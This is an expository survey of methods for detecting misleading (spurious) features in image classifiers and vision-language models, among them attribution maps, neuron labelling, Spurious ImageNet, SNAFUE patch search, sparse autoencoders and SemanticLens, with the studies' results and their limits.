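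The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees, and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, the images of one class carried a misleading cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85 per cent of them to the cue's class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10 per cent. They then tested attribution maps, a concept test called TCAV, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

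If an inspector suspects that a network relies on the tag, attribution maps can help confirm it. On tagged X-rays of hands, the maps of networks that relied on the tag were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlights only the tag (0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical). But the maps of normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag, also resembled the ideal map (0.46 to 0.61), so an inspector could easily mistake a normal network for a faulty one.

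If nobody suspects the tag, the inspector may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods then give no reliable warning. Their results for the hand X-rays are a little puzzling, because the maps from normal and faulty networks did differ. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they call weak. But maps from two normal networks may differ just as much, and Denain and Steinhardt's score corrects for this variation. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight a tag.

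Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group about possible misleading cues and left the other in the dark. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
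| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty network. Without the warning, people with attribution maps or TCAV just rated it somewhat lower than the normal one. TCAV works well for confirming a suspicion because it measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test whether the network relies on it.

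The noodle case shows that suspecting a correlation is harder than testing for it. Once somebody suspects noodles, a patch test or a few dozen photographs of frying pans is enough to test the suspicion, and an atlas is no longer needed. An atlas can help somebody think of noodles, among the many things that could appear in a kitchen, because nobody has to name a concept in advance. It also draws on the whole training set, including the photographs with the cue, so the result for inspectors who see only clean images doesn't transfer directly. But an atlas made from untagged X-rays would fail in the same way as the attribution maps.

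Even with the right photographs, an inspector has to notice the relevant picture and find it suspicious. A hospital tag would probably stand out among bones. Noodles look natural next to a wok, and an inspector might have missed them without the plot comparing "wok" with "frying pan". A blurred background would be even harder to spot. Most of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested performed poorly on blur even when the cue was known, and an atlas picture of a blurred area could look like a failed visualization.

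To reduce the inspector's work, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained vision model's activations into concepts without using bias labels, then tests whether one of them isolates the misleading attribute. This is relevant to atlases, which assume that a cue occupies its own place among the activations, but the test doesn't involve people reading pictures. In *DEXTER*, 100 online workers judged how well its generated pictures matched the parts of an image that a classifier attends to. This measures agreement with a known answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have discovered a cue from the pictures alone.

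### No test of a complete atlas

None of these studies gave people a complete activation atlas of a network with a planted correlation. Caricatures only invert activations, and the patterns in the study by Sixt and colleagues only group them. The study with pathologists used complete atlases, but it measured whether experts agreed on what the cells showed, in a classifier with no planted fault. The case that atlases help find faults therefore still rests on the examples from 2019, where the researchers knew the method extremely well and chose which pairs of classes to present.

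The missing experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could paste umbrellas into 60 per cent of the training photographs of one class and 5 per cent of those of a similar class, train InceptionV1, and confirm with a patch test that the network uses the umbrellas. Inspectors would then spend an hour with either an atlas or a grid of photographs sorted by logit, and write down every correlation they suspect, without a list of options. Some inspectors should unknowingly get an unaltered network, to measure how often people report umbrellas that play no role. The researchers would also have to run a patch test for every other suspected correlation, because an inspector who misses the umbrellas may have found a real correlation that nobody planted.

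## Finding misleading features across ImageNet with human labels

Someone browsing an atlas has to decide which classes to compare and which of thousands of pictures to investigate. Several research groups have replaced this with a fixed procedure: a program picks a few candidate features for each class, and a person looks at every candidate and marks it as core or misleading.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

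An early version of this idea uses heatmaps of individual photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people around it.) The heatmaps divide the score for a class among the photograph's pixels. The calculation runs backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2.

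For one classifier, the heatmaps of horse photographs were brightest in the lower left corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text there that named the picture's source. Cutting the text out weakened the classification, and pasting it into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". (This classifier was of an older type, based on Fisher vectors. For a neural network trained on the same photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.)

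Checking heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. The researchers' method, SpRAy, shrinks all the heatmaps of a class to the same size and uses spectral clustering to group similar ones, so a person has only a few groups to check. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; source text in upright photographs; and source text in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so a program had padded the edges, and the plain blue padding around aeroplanes had become evidence for "aeroplane".

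The text and the padding occupy a fixed place in the image. SpRAy split the same text into two groups because the text's position depends on the shape of the photograph. Noodles can appear anywhere in the image, so their heatmaps might not form a group. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that SpRAy was unreliable at finding misleading features, especially when they appear with the object, as noodles do with woks.

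### Five neurons per class

Singla and Feizi use the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the logits of a ResNet50. Each neuron contributes its activation times a weight to a class's logit. For each class, they average these contributions over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and keep the five neurons with the highest averages.

The neurons came from an adversarially robust network, which is trained on images altered to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things that people recognize, and using gradient ascent to raise a neuron's activation changes the image visibly instead of adding fine noise. This training also lowers accuracy. The network classifies 57.9 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with about 80 per cent for good ordinary versions of the same design. The labels therefore describe a network that few people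 would use, and separate tests are needed to show that they also apply to other networks.

For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five photographs of the class that activate it most, a heatmap for each, and a version of each photograph altered to activate the neuron more. The altered version helps when the heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration strengthened only the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary examples. They then judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and it counted as misleading if a majority chose either of the last two answers.

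The study covered 232 classes, mostly ones that several networks classified very well or very poorly. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons, five per class, as misleading, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were misleading. Neurons ranked fourth or fifth were misleading more often than those ranked higher, so checking more neurons per class would probably have revealed more misleading ones.

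In a second study, workers checked whether each misleading neuron responds to the same thing in more photographs. Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs of the class that activate the neuron most, and showed workers the top five and bottom five with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95 per cent), a majority said both sets of heatmaps highlighted the same thing. This supports using the heatmaps to locate a feature in many photographs, but it doesn't measure how well workers agree on what is misleading. A later comparison in *Spurious Features Everywhere* suggests they sometimes agreed poorly. For the class "groom", four neurons had very similar photographs and heatmaps, yet workers had marked three as misleading and one as core, mostly by votes of three to two.

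In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. People marked 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs as misleading, and these 630 pairs covered 357 classes.

To test whether ordinary networks use these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the parts of a photograph that a heatmap highlights. An ordinary ResNet50 recognized 95.4 per cent of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the misleading regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all the labelled classes, noise on misleading regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on core regions in each of four ordinary networks.

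*Spurious Features Everywhere* objects that this does not show whether a misleading feature alone can produce the label. For example, a network may need water in the image to recognize a drake, yet not label every pond as a drake.

### Principal components of one class

Ranking neurons by their average contribution is also a poor way to find features that occur in only some photographs of a class. Suppose one neuron detects a hummingbird's body and contributes 1 to the "hummingbird" logit in every photograph of the class. Another detects bird feeders and contributes 4 in 15 per cent of the photographs and nothing in the rest. The feeder neuron's average is only 0.6, so several neurons for bodies, wings and beaks could fill the top five and exclude it. But its contribution has a variance of about 2, while the body neuron's doesn't vary at all.

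*Spurious Features Everywhere* therefore looks for variation. Write ψ(x) for the list of 2,048 contributions to a class's logit for a photograph x, and m for the average of this list over the class's training photographs. Principal component analysis finds the direction v₁ along which the lists vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The contribution of component l to the logit is

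αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψ(x) − m) · vₗ)

and the logit is α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … plus a constant that is the same for every photograph.

For example, if there are two neurons, with v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (0.6, −0.8), and a photograph's contributions exceed the class average by (2, 1), then α₁ = 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and α₂ = −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. Their sum, 3, is how far the photograph's logit lies above the class average. This split is exact, like the attributions at mixed5b, but it applies to the photograph as a whole, whereas an atlas has a separate attribution for each position.

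The researchers generated a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variation. They started from plain grey and used gradient ascent to raise α, with a limit on the total change. Like Singla and Feizi, they used a robust network. For each class, a person then judged the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class.

Starting from grey makes this a harder test than altering a photograph that already contains the feature. For the second component of "hummingbird", the picture shows a feeder without a bird. If the classifier confidently labels such a picture "hummingbird", that suggests a feeder alone is enough to produce the label. The person marked a component as misleading only if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training photographs with the highest α all contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoided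 the object. Labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 marked components and rejected 15. Nobody rechecked the unmarked ones, so the number of misleading features the first person overlooked is unknown.

| Labels | Classes | Candidates judged | Marked as misleading | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 1,160 | 160 | 93 |
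| Moayeri and colleagues | 1,000 | 5,000 | 630 | 357 |
| *Spurious Features Everywhere* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 322 | 233 |

The lower count in the last row partly reflects stricter criteria. When the researchers applied their method to Singla and Feizi's network, the components were more varied than the neurons. For "king snake", the top five neurons responded to nearly the same photographs and all counted as core, while the fourth component responded to hands, presumably of people holding the snake. The researchers counted hands as misleading by Singla and Feizi's looser criteria and did not check whether a photograph of hands alone produces the label "king snake".

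### Feeders without hummingbirds

They did run that check for 100 other features. They sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a separate collection, by α and picked 75 for each feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature without the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 photographs, including feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. In another of the researchers' examples, several classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

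Fireboats and fountains also share a feature, jets of water, as woks and frying pans share noodles. The jets appear more often in photographs of fireboats, and many photographs of fountains end up with the label "fireboat". The atlas for "fireboat" had also linked water to the class.

For the hummingbird class, a classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a randomly chosen image of a hummingbird than to a randomly chosen image of a feeder. The researchers averaged these scores over all 100 classes. A classifier that ignored the misleading features should score 1. The robust network scored 0.63. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored between 0.75 and 0.88, and transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, mostly scored around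 0.9. This may be because the larger version has separate classes for some of the misleading features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus.

A network can score highly on a class and still have a serious fault. One network scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70 per cent of photographs of handwriting without a quill. It also labelled every ice hockey photograph without a visible puck as "puck".

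The dataset can't show how often feeders in general fool a classifier, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had already got wrong. They also collected ten photographs each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole" without this filter, and the robust network gave the misleading label to 6, 8 and 7 respectively. This is a small sample from three classes where a fault was already known, but it shows that the errors also occur without the filter.

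### Sorting photographs by the misleading feature

Moayeri and colleagues found a way to measure the effect without new photographs. They rank the photographs of a class by how strongly they activate its misleading neurons:

spuriosity = average over misleading neurons of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

Suppose "otter" has one misleading neuron, for water, with a mean activation of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A photograph of an otter in a river with an activation of 8 gets a spuriosity of 2, and one of an otter on land with an activation of 1 gets −1.5. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs minus that on the ten lowest-ranked.

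All 89 networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the 357 classes. Classes with a large gap in one network tended to have a large gap in others (the average correlation between two networks was 0.69). They conclude that the training data matter much more than the design of the network. That is plausible, but part of the correlation may come from the choice of test photographs. Every network was tested on the same 20 photographs per class, and if several of the low-ranked otters are small or half hidden, every network will tend to miss them.

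In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the networks did worse when the misleading feature was present. On "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower for the photographs that showed the most of the car. The car body is a misleading feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for several classes of car, and it favours those classes more. Some of the "car wheel" labels are also questionable, since the photographs mostly show a car. Almost two thirds of the misleading features were core features of another class.

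### A final layer with fewer weights

Judging five or ten candidates makes sense only if they account for most of what the classifier does. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this by switching off parts of the final layer. They also trained a replacement that uses only 20 to 30 neurons per class. The replacement minimizes the usual error plus a penalty:

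penalty = λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α) × ½ × sum of w²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the balance between its two parts. The first part makes the layer sparse. It adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a neuron that reduces the error by less than this penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. In the second part, the penalty per unit shrinks with the weight, so by itself it would leave many small weights.

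The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50, in per cent:

| Neurons in use | Normal final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| The ten with the largest weights for each class | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| All except those ten | 55.2 | 10.8 |

A sparse final layer lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, but ten neurons per class then account for almost all of the classifier's accuracy. With a normal final layer, the classifier is nearly as accurate without those ten neurons as with them alone. In a robust ResNet50 with a normal final layer, the top ten reached only 29.0 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for all neurons. Singla and Feizi took their five neurons per class from a network of this kind. They chose neurons by average contribution instead of weight, which should capture more, but their labels probably still miss much of the evidence the network uses.

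People also understood the sparse layer better. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers visualizations of five neurons that a robust network uses for an unnamed class, and asked which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. Workers chose correctly 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the normal one (chance is 33 per cent).

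To look for misleading features, they picked 1,000 pairs of classes for each type of final layer, in which both classes gave a large weight to the same neuron. Workers saw three photographs from each class that activated the neuron strongly, described what the photographs had in common, and said whether it was part of the object in each class. The workers saw no heatmaps, and Singla and Feizi object that photographs may have several things in common, so workers can pick the wrong one. Using two classes reduces this problem because photographs from two classes have fewer things in common.

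Wong and colleagues tried out two of the descriptions by editing photographs, much as in a patch test. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". In some cases, the edits also made the original classifier misclassify the image. Wong and colleagues show only a few examples and give no success rate.

### Repairs and their cost

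Once people have marked a component as misleading, the simplest repair is to subtract it. SpuFix, the method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, removes a misleading component's contribution to the logit whenever the contribution is positive:

new logit = old logit − sum of max(αₗ, 0) over the misleading components

If the feeder adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit, SpuFix subtracts 3. It also subtracts 3 when a real hummingbird is at the feeder, so that photograph may get the wrong label. To repair another network without new labels, the researchers look for the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with α across the class's training photographs.

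| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score on Spurious ImageNet before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, with extra training data | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The repair works well on the robust network that supplied the components. On the 30 photographs collected without a filter, the number of misleading labels fell from 21 to 7. On the other networks, the repair has almost no downside but also changes little, perhaps because the matching direction captures only part of how these networks represent the feature.

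Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layers of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs of each of the 357 classes, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor. Retraining reduced the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap, so the choice of photographs matters. But the researchers used the same neurons to choose the training photographs and to rank the test photographs, so the result provides little evidence about misleading features that nobody labelled.

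Any successful repair is likely to lower accuracy somewhat, because the validation photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs. After cropping, some validation photographs of "puck" and "balance beam" don't show the object at all, so a classifier can get them right only by using the surroundings.

Correcting a misleading correlation can also create the opposite one. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that flags toxic comments, which its developers had trained to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. The model now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences made the sparse version classify 74.4 per cent of them as non-toxic, and the original version 62.2 per cent. A test that only measured whether these words still raised the toxicity score would have missed this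 problem.

### Compared with browsing an atlas

Labelling is much faster than inspecting an atlas plot for every pair of classes. One person went through all of ImageNet's classes in 13 hours, or about 45 seconds per class. At 45 seconds per plot, looking at every pair would take more than 6,000 hours, and a thorough look surely takes longer than that.

Neither approach requires anyone to name a feature in advance, so both can turn up surprises such as the graffiti on freight cars. Moayeri and colleagues also applied theirs to a set of face photographs that researchers often use to study a known correlation between hair colour and gender. They found neurons for "blond hair" and "brown hair" that responded to faces, and the photographs at the two ends of the ranking differed in skin colour. On Waterbirds, a dataset whose designers deliberately matched birds to backgrounds, they found neurons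 for the backgrounds. Although the researchers already knew about this correlation, the result is still a check against a planted correlation, which the atlas has never had.

The label sets agree only partly. Singla and Feizi's approach found no misleading feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) point out that the extended labels list none for nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes, and regard this as a limit of the method. A class without a label may therefore still have a misleading feature.

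The labelling routines would also tend to miss faults like the baseball. Their candidates come with photographs of the class, and photographs of great white sharks don't show baseballs. Workers would see teeth, which are a core feature, and wouldn't flag a fault. Even if a generated picture showed stitching, the rule that the training photographs must also contain it would exclude it. Wong and colleagues' task is an exception, because it shows two classes that share a neuron side by side. If "baseball" and "great white shark" shared one in the final layer, workers would see the stitching next to the teeth. An atlas can also reveal a detector that responds to both in earlier layers, where features correspond less closely to whole classes.

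### Labelling the errors of vision-language models

Many current systems answer questions about pictures in words and have no final layer with one logit per class. Some recent audits of such models, including *DASH* (2025), *SpurLens* and *SPELUNKA* (2026), leave out the human judge. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept people in the process but started from a model's mistakes instead of its neurons.

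The researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then proposed a misleading feature for 1,717 of these errors, and human annotators accepted 194. In one, an umbrella leads a model to say it is raining although the sun is shining. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

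All 15 models in the test, from 2025 or earlier, scored below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing on the original 124 images. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers had selected images that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test. The best model, o4-mini, answered 51 per cent correctly when the misleading feature was present, compared with 82 per cent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

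The models did better when the prompt warned them about misleading features. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images, for example, rose from 16 to 42 per cent. Retraining helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on original images for others. Its accuracy rose from 35 to 78 per cent, but it lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, a far larger loss than the repairs to ImageNet classifiers caused. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had depended on its shortcuts to do well. It may also have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in nearly every training example. This would improve its results on the test and worsen them on everything else.

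## Automatic search for misleading features

The labelling methods cover ImageNet in hours, but a person still has to judge every candidate. In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated the patch test, so that a program does most of this work. Their method, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of ordinary pictures for ones that make a classifier mistake one class for another. Later methods search inside the network or use a language model to plan the experiments. Some of them can find correlations that nobody suspected, while others only check a list that somebody supplies.

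### From artificial patches to ordinary pictures

Trying every picture would take too long. Casper and colleagues collected 265,457 of them, and pasting each one into 50 photographs would mean running the network more than 13 million times for a single pair of classes. SNAFUE narrows the search in four steps, shown here for "photocopier" and "printer":

1. Optimize ten artificial patches that make the network answer "printer" wherever they appear in a photograph of a photocopier.
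2. Run the artificial patches and the ordinary pictures through the network, and record their activations in the last layer before the logits.
3. Keep the 300 ordinary pictures whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of an artificial patch. Leave out any picture for which "printer" is among the network's top ten classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of photocopiers, at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "printer" most.

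For this pair, the search found that cats make the network mistake photocopiers for printers. The network's activations show which ordinary pictures resemble the artificial patches, so nobody has to interpret the patches themselves.

The researchers knew of nine successful patch attacks on ImageNet classifiers that used ordinary pictures as patches, including the three from 2019. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. In most cases, its patches showed features similar to the original ones, along with some that the earlier work had not identified.

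For a broader test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confuses with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9 per cent) succeeded on at least half of the photographs. As a control, they cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them at the same ratio. Of those, 10.4 per cent succeeded.

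This control is closer to a ceiling than to a measure of chance, because a patch cut from a photograph of a printer shows part of a real printer, and a network that labels it "printer" is responding to genuine evidence. Such patches still fail about nine times in ten, so SNAFUE's low success rate doesn't mean that most of its features are irrelevant to the network. Pictures chosen from outside the target class worked about two thirds as often as pieces of the target itself.

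The control doesn't show how much the search in activation space contributes. Some pictures may work between easily confused classes just because they cover the right part of the photograph. Screening 300 randomly chosen pictures the same way would provide a baseline. The final scores also seem to come from the same 50 validation photographs as the screening, which would inflate both percentages.

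SNAFUE did much worse with unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, since a car's vision system that made this mistake might miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although 54 per cent succeeded on at least one photograph.

SNAFUE can find unsuspected features because nobody has to name one in advance. But the collection of pictures must contain the feature, and the rule in the third step can remove it. The rule is meant to exclude pictures of the target class, but it would also exclude a bird feeder that the network labels "hummingbird", even though that mislabeling is a serious fault. A person still has to look at the ten patches, say what they have in common and decide what kind of fault they reveal. For example, the network mistakes tandem bicycles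 for tricycles in pictures with young children, which probably reflects the training photographs. It also treats red and orange cars as evidence for "fiddler crab", which looks more like a shared detector.

### Splitting an activation vector into parts

A patch of noodles in a pan doesn't show whether the noodles or the pan changed the answer. An atlas has the same problem, because each cell shows an activation vector as a whole. Sparse autoencoders address this by writing each vector as a sum of a few learned directions:

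h ≈ ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b

Here the w's are directions in activation space, b is a constant vector, and each z says how much of a direction is present. The directions are the same for all photographs, but the amounts differ. A small network computes the amounts from h, usually in a way that makes most of them zero. A common form of training minimizes the average of

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

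The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total of the amounts, which favours descriptions that use few directions. The directions must have a fixed length, such as 1, because otherwise training could shrink the amounts by making the directions longer.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three directions: pan = (0.6, 0.8), noodles = (1, 0) and fur = (0, 1). A position where noodles lie in a pan gives h = (7, 4). With b = 0 and λ = 0.1, these are some of the ways to describe it:

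| Description | Squared error | Total amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × pan + 4 × noodles | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 7 × noodles + 4 × fur | 0 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 7.4 × pan | 10.24 | 7.4 | 10.98 |

The first two descriptions are both exact, and the penalty favours the one with pan and noodles. (It would also reduce the two amounts slightly, which the table ignores.)

Once the parts are separated, each can be changed on its own. Suppose each unit of the first neuron raises the "wok" logit relative to "frying pan" by 0.5, and each unit of the second lowers it by 0.25. The whole vector then raises "wok" relative to "frying pan" by 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Setting the noodle part to zero leaves (3, 4), which raises it by only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The noodle part therefore accounts for 2 of the 2.5. An atlas would show only the total.

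The loss doesn't guarantee that the directions match things people have names for. If pans with noodles are common in the training images, the autoencoder may learn a single direction for the combination. A direction pointing exactly at (7, 4) would need an amount of about 8.1, so its loss would be 0.81, lower than the 0.9 for separate parts. This is a risk in a search for misleading features, because the search is for features that often appear with the object.

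### Changing one feature and drawing the result

The learned directions come without names. Researchers usually name one by looking at the photographs that activate it most, but two features that often occur together can have nearly the same top photographs. In November 2026, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, proposed changing the amount of one feature and turning the altered vectors back into a picture:

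h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 2 doubles it. In the example above, γ = 0 for noodles changes (7, 4) to (3, 4). The formula adds only the change to the original vector, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the result. The method alters only the image squares that account for most of the feature's activation. It then passes the vectors through the rest of the vision model, and a separate decoder generates an image from them. If the noodles disappear and the pan remains, the feature probably represents noodles.

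To test these pictures, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, different kinds of evidence about a feature. They then asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features of the vision model DINOv3, on a dataset of bird species and on ImageNet. Guessing would give 50%.

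| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus altered images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus altered images | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The altered images helped a little on birds and hurt slightly on ImageNet. With a second vision model, SigLIP 2, they helped slightly on ImageNet too. Adding photographs with low activation is much simpler and helped more in all of these comparisons.

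The test also excluded features with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background, so it provides little evidence about the features most likely to be misleading. And the decoder has learned what photographs look like, so it could add noodles that the feature doesn't represent, as an image generator can when it serves as a learned prior. The method makes unnamed features easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose which features to look at and judge whether a class should depend on them.

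### Flagging features from the connections between layers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the judgement as well. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate part of a vision transformer's computation. A transcoder represents this part's input in one layer as a few features, then uses them to predict the part's outputs in that layer and later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, its loss has one term for errors and one for sparsity. Its weights connect features in different layers, so researchers can read from them how strongly a feature for graffiti tends to activate a feature for freight cars.

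Large weights alone are a poor guide because they can link features that are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by how often the two features are active in the same image. For 50 ImageNet classes, they took the ten features with the strongest connections and replaced each feature's activation with its average. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent. Replacing random features did not lower it, so the connections identify features that matter.

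The method searches for misleading features by looking for those that are strongly connected to the class but seldom active in a mixed set of photographs of it. It picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Nobody supplied these features, but *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported both, and Chen and colleagues show results for only these two classes.

Chen and colleagues' rule can put features in the wrong category, because it counts a feature as "causal" if it has a strong connection and is often active in photographs of the class. In the invented training set from earlier, 60 of 100 woks contain noodles, so noodles could well count as causal. A shark's open mouth, which is a core feature but isn't visible in every photograph, might count as misleading. How often a feature appears doesn't determine whether it is part of what the label means, so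 a person still has to check the list. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people have to interpret the features.

Separating features should also make it easier to remove a misleading one. Chen and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, with a classifier based on CLIP. They compared the features active in images with water and with land backgrounds, kept those common to both, and replaced the rest with their averages. With the transcoder, accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48 to 71 per cent, compared with 53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 56 for a variant. The transcoder's accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 98 to 95 per cent. The procedure needs images sorted by background, so someone must already know that the background is the problem.

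*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar confirmation. For each of seven ImageNet classes with a known misleading feature, the researchers started from an image that contained the feature, and their method identified it among the parts of the network that matter most.

### Searching a network by text

An inspector with a particular feature in mind needs to know which of a network's thousands of neurons respond to it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, made neurons searchable. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the photographs that activate it most (30 are enough on ImageNet) and crops them to the relevant part. A version of CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. Since CLIP places images and text in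 the same space, one can type "watermark" and rank all neurons by

match = similarity to "watermark" − similarity to an empty prompt

In a ResNet50, this search found neurons for watermarks and other text on top of images. A search for "person" found, among others, a neuron for dark skin, which the network also uses for "steel drum".

A text search finds only the features an inspector thinks to look for. SemanticLens can also reveal unsuspected features, through neurons that match no expected concept. Dreyer and colleagues listed the concepts they expected for the class "ox" and looked by hand at the important neurons that matched none of them. Three of these responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all common in the training photographs of oxen. Looking only at unmatched neurons saves a lot of work, but it could miss a neuron that responds to several things. For example, a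 neuron that responded to both a shark's teeth and a baseball's stitching might match "teeth" and be accepted as valid.

To measure the effect, the researchers generated pictures without oxen that showed palm trees, carts or Indian people, separately and together. When the pictures showed only one of these features, a real ox photograph had a higher "ox" logit than a generated picture at least 98 per cent of the time. When they showed all three, this fell to 91 per cent, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of the pictures. Each feature has only a small effect by itself, so a patch test with a single palm tree might have found nothing.

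Dreyer and colleagues then checked 26 more classes and found that the network used misleading or background features in all of them, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This result shows that such features are common among the neurons that contribute to a class, but not that they often lead to wrong labels.

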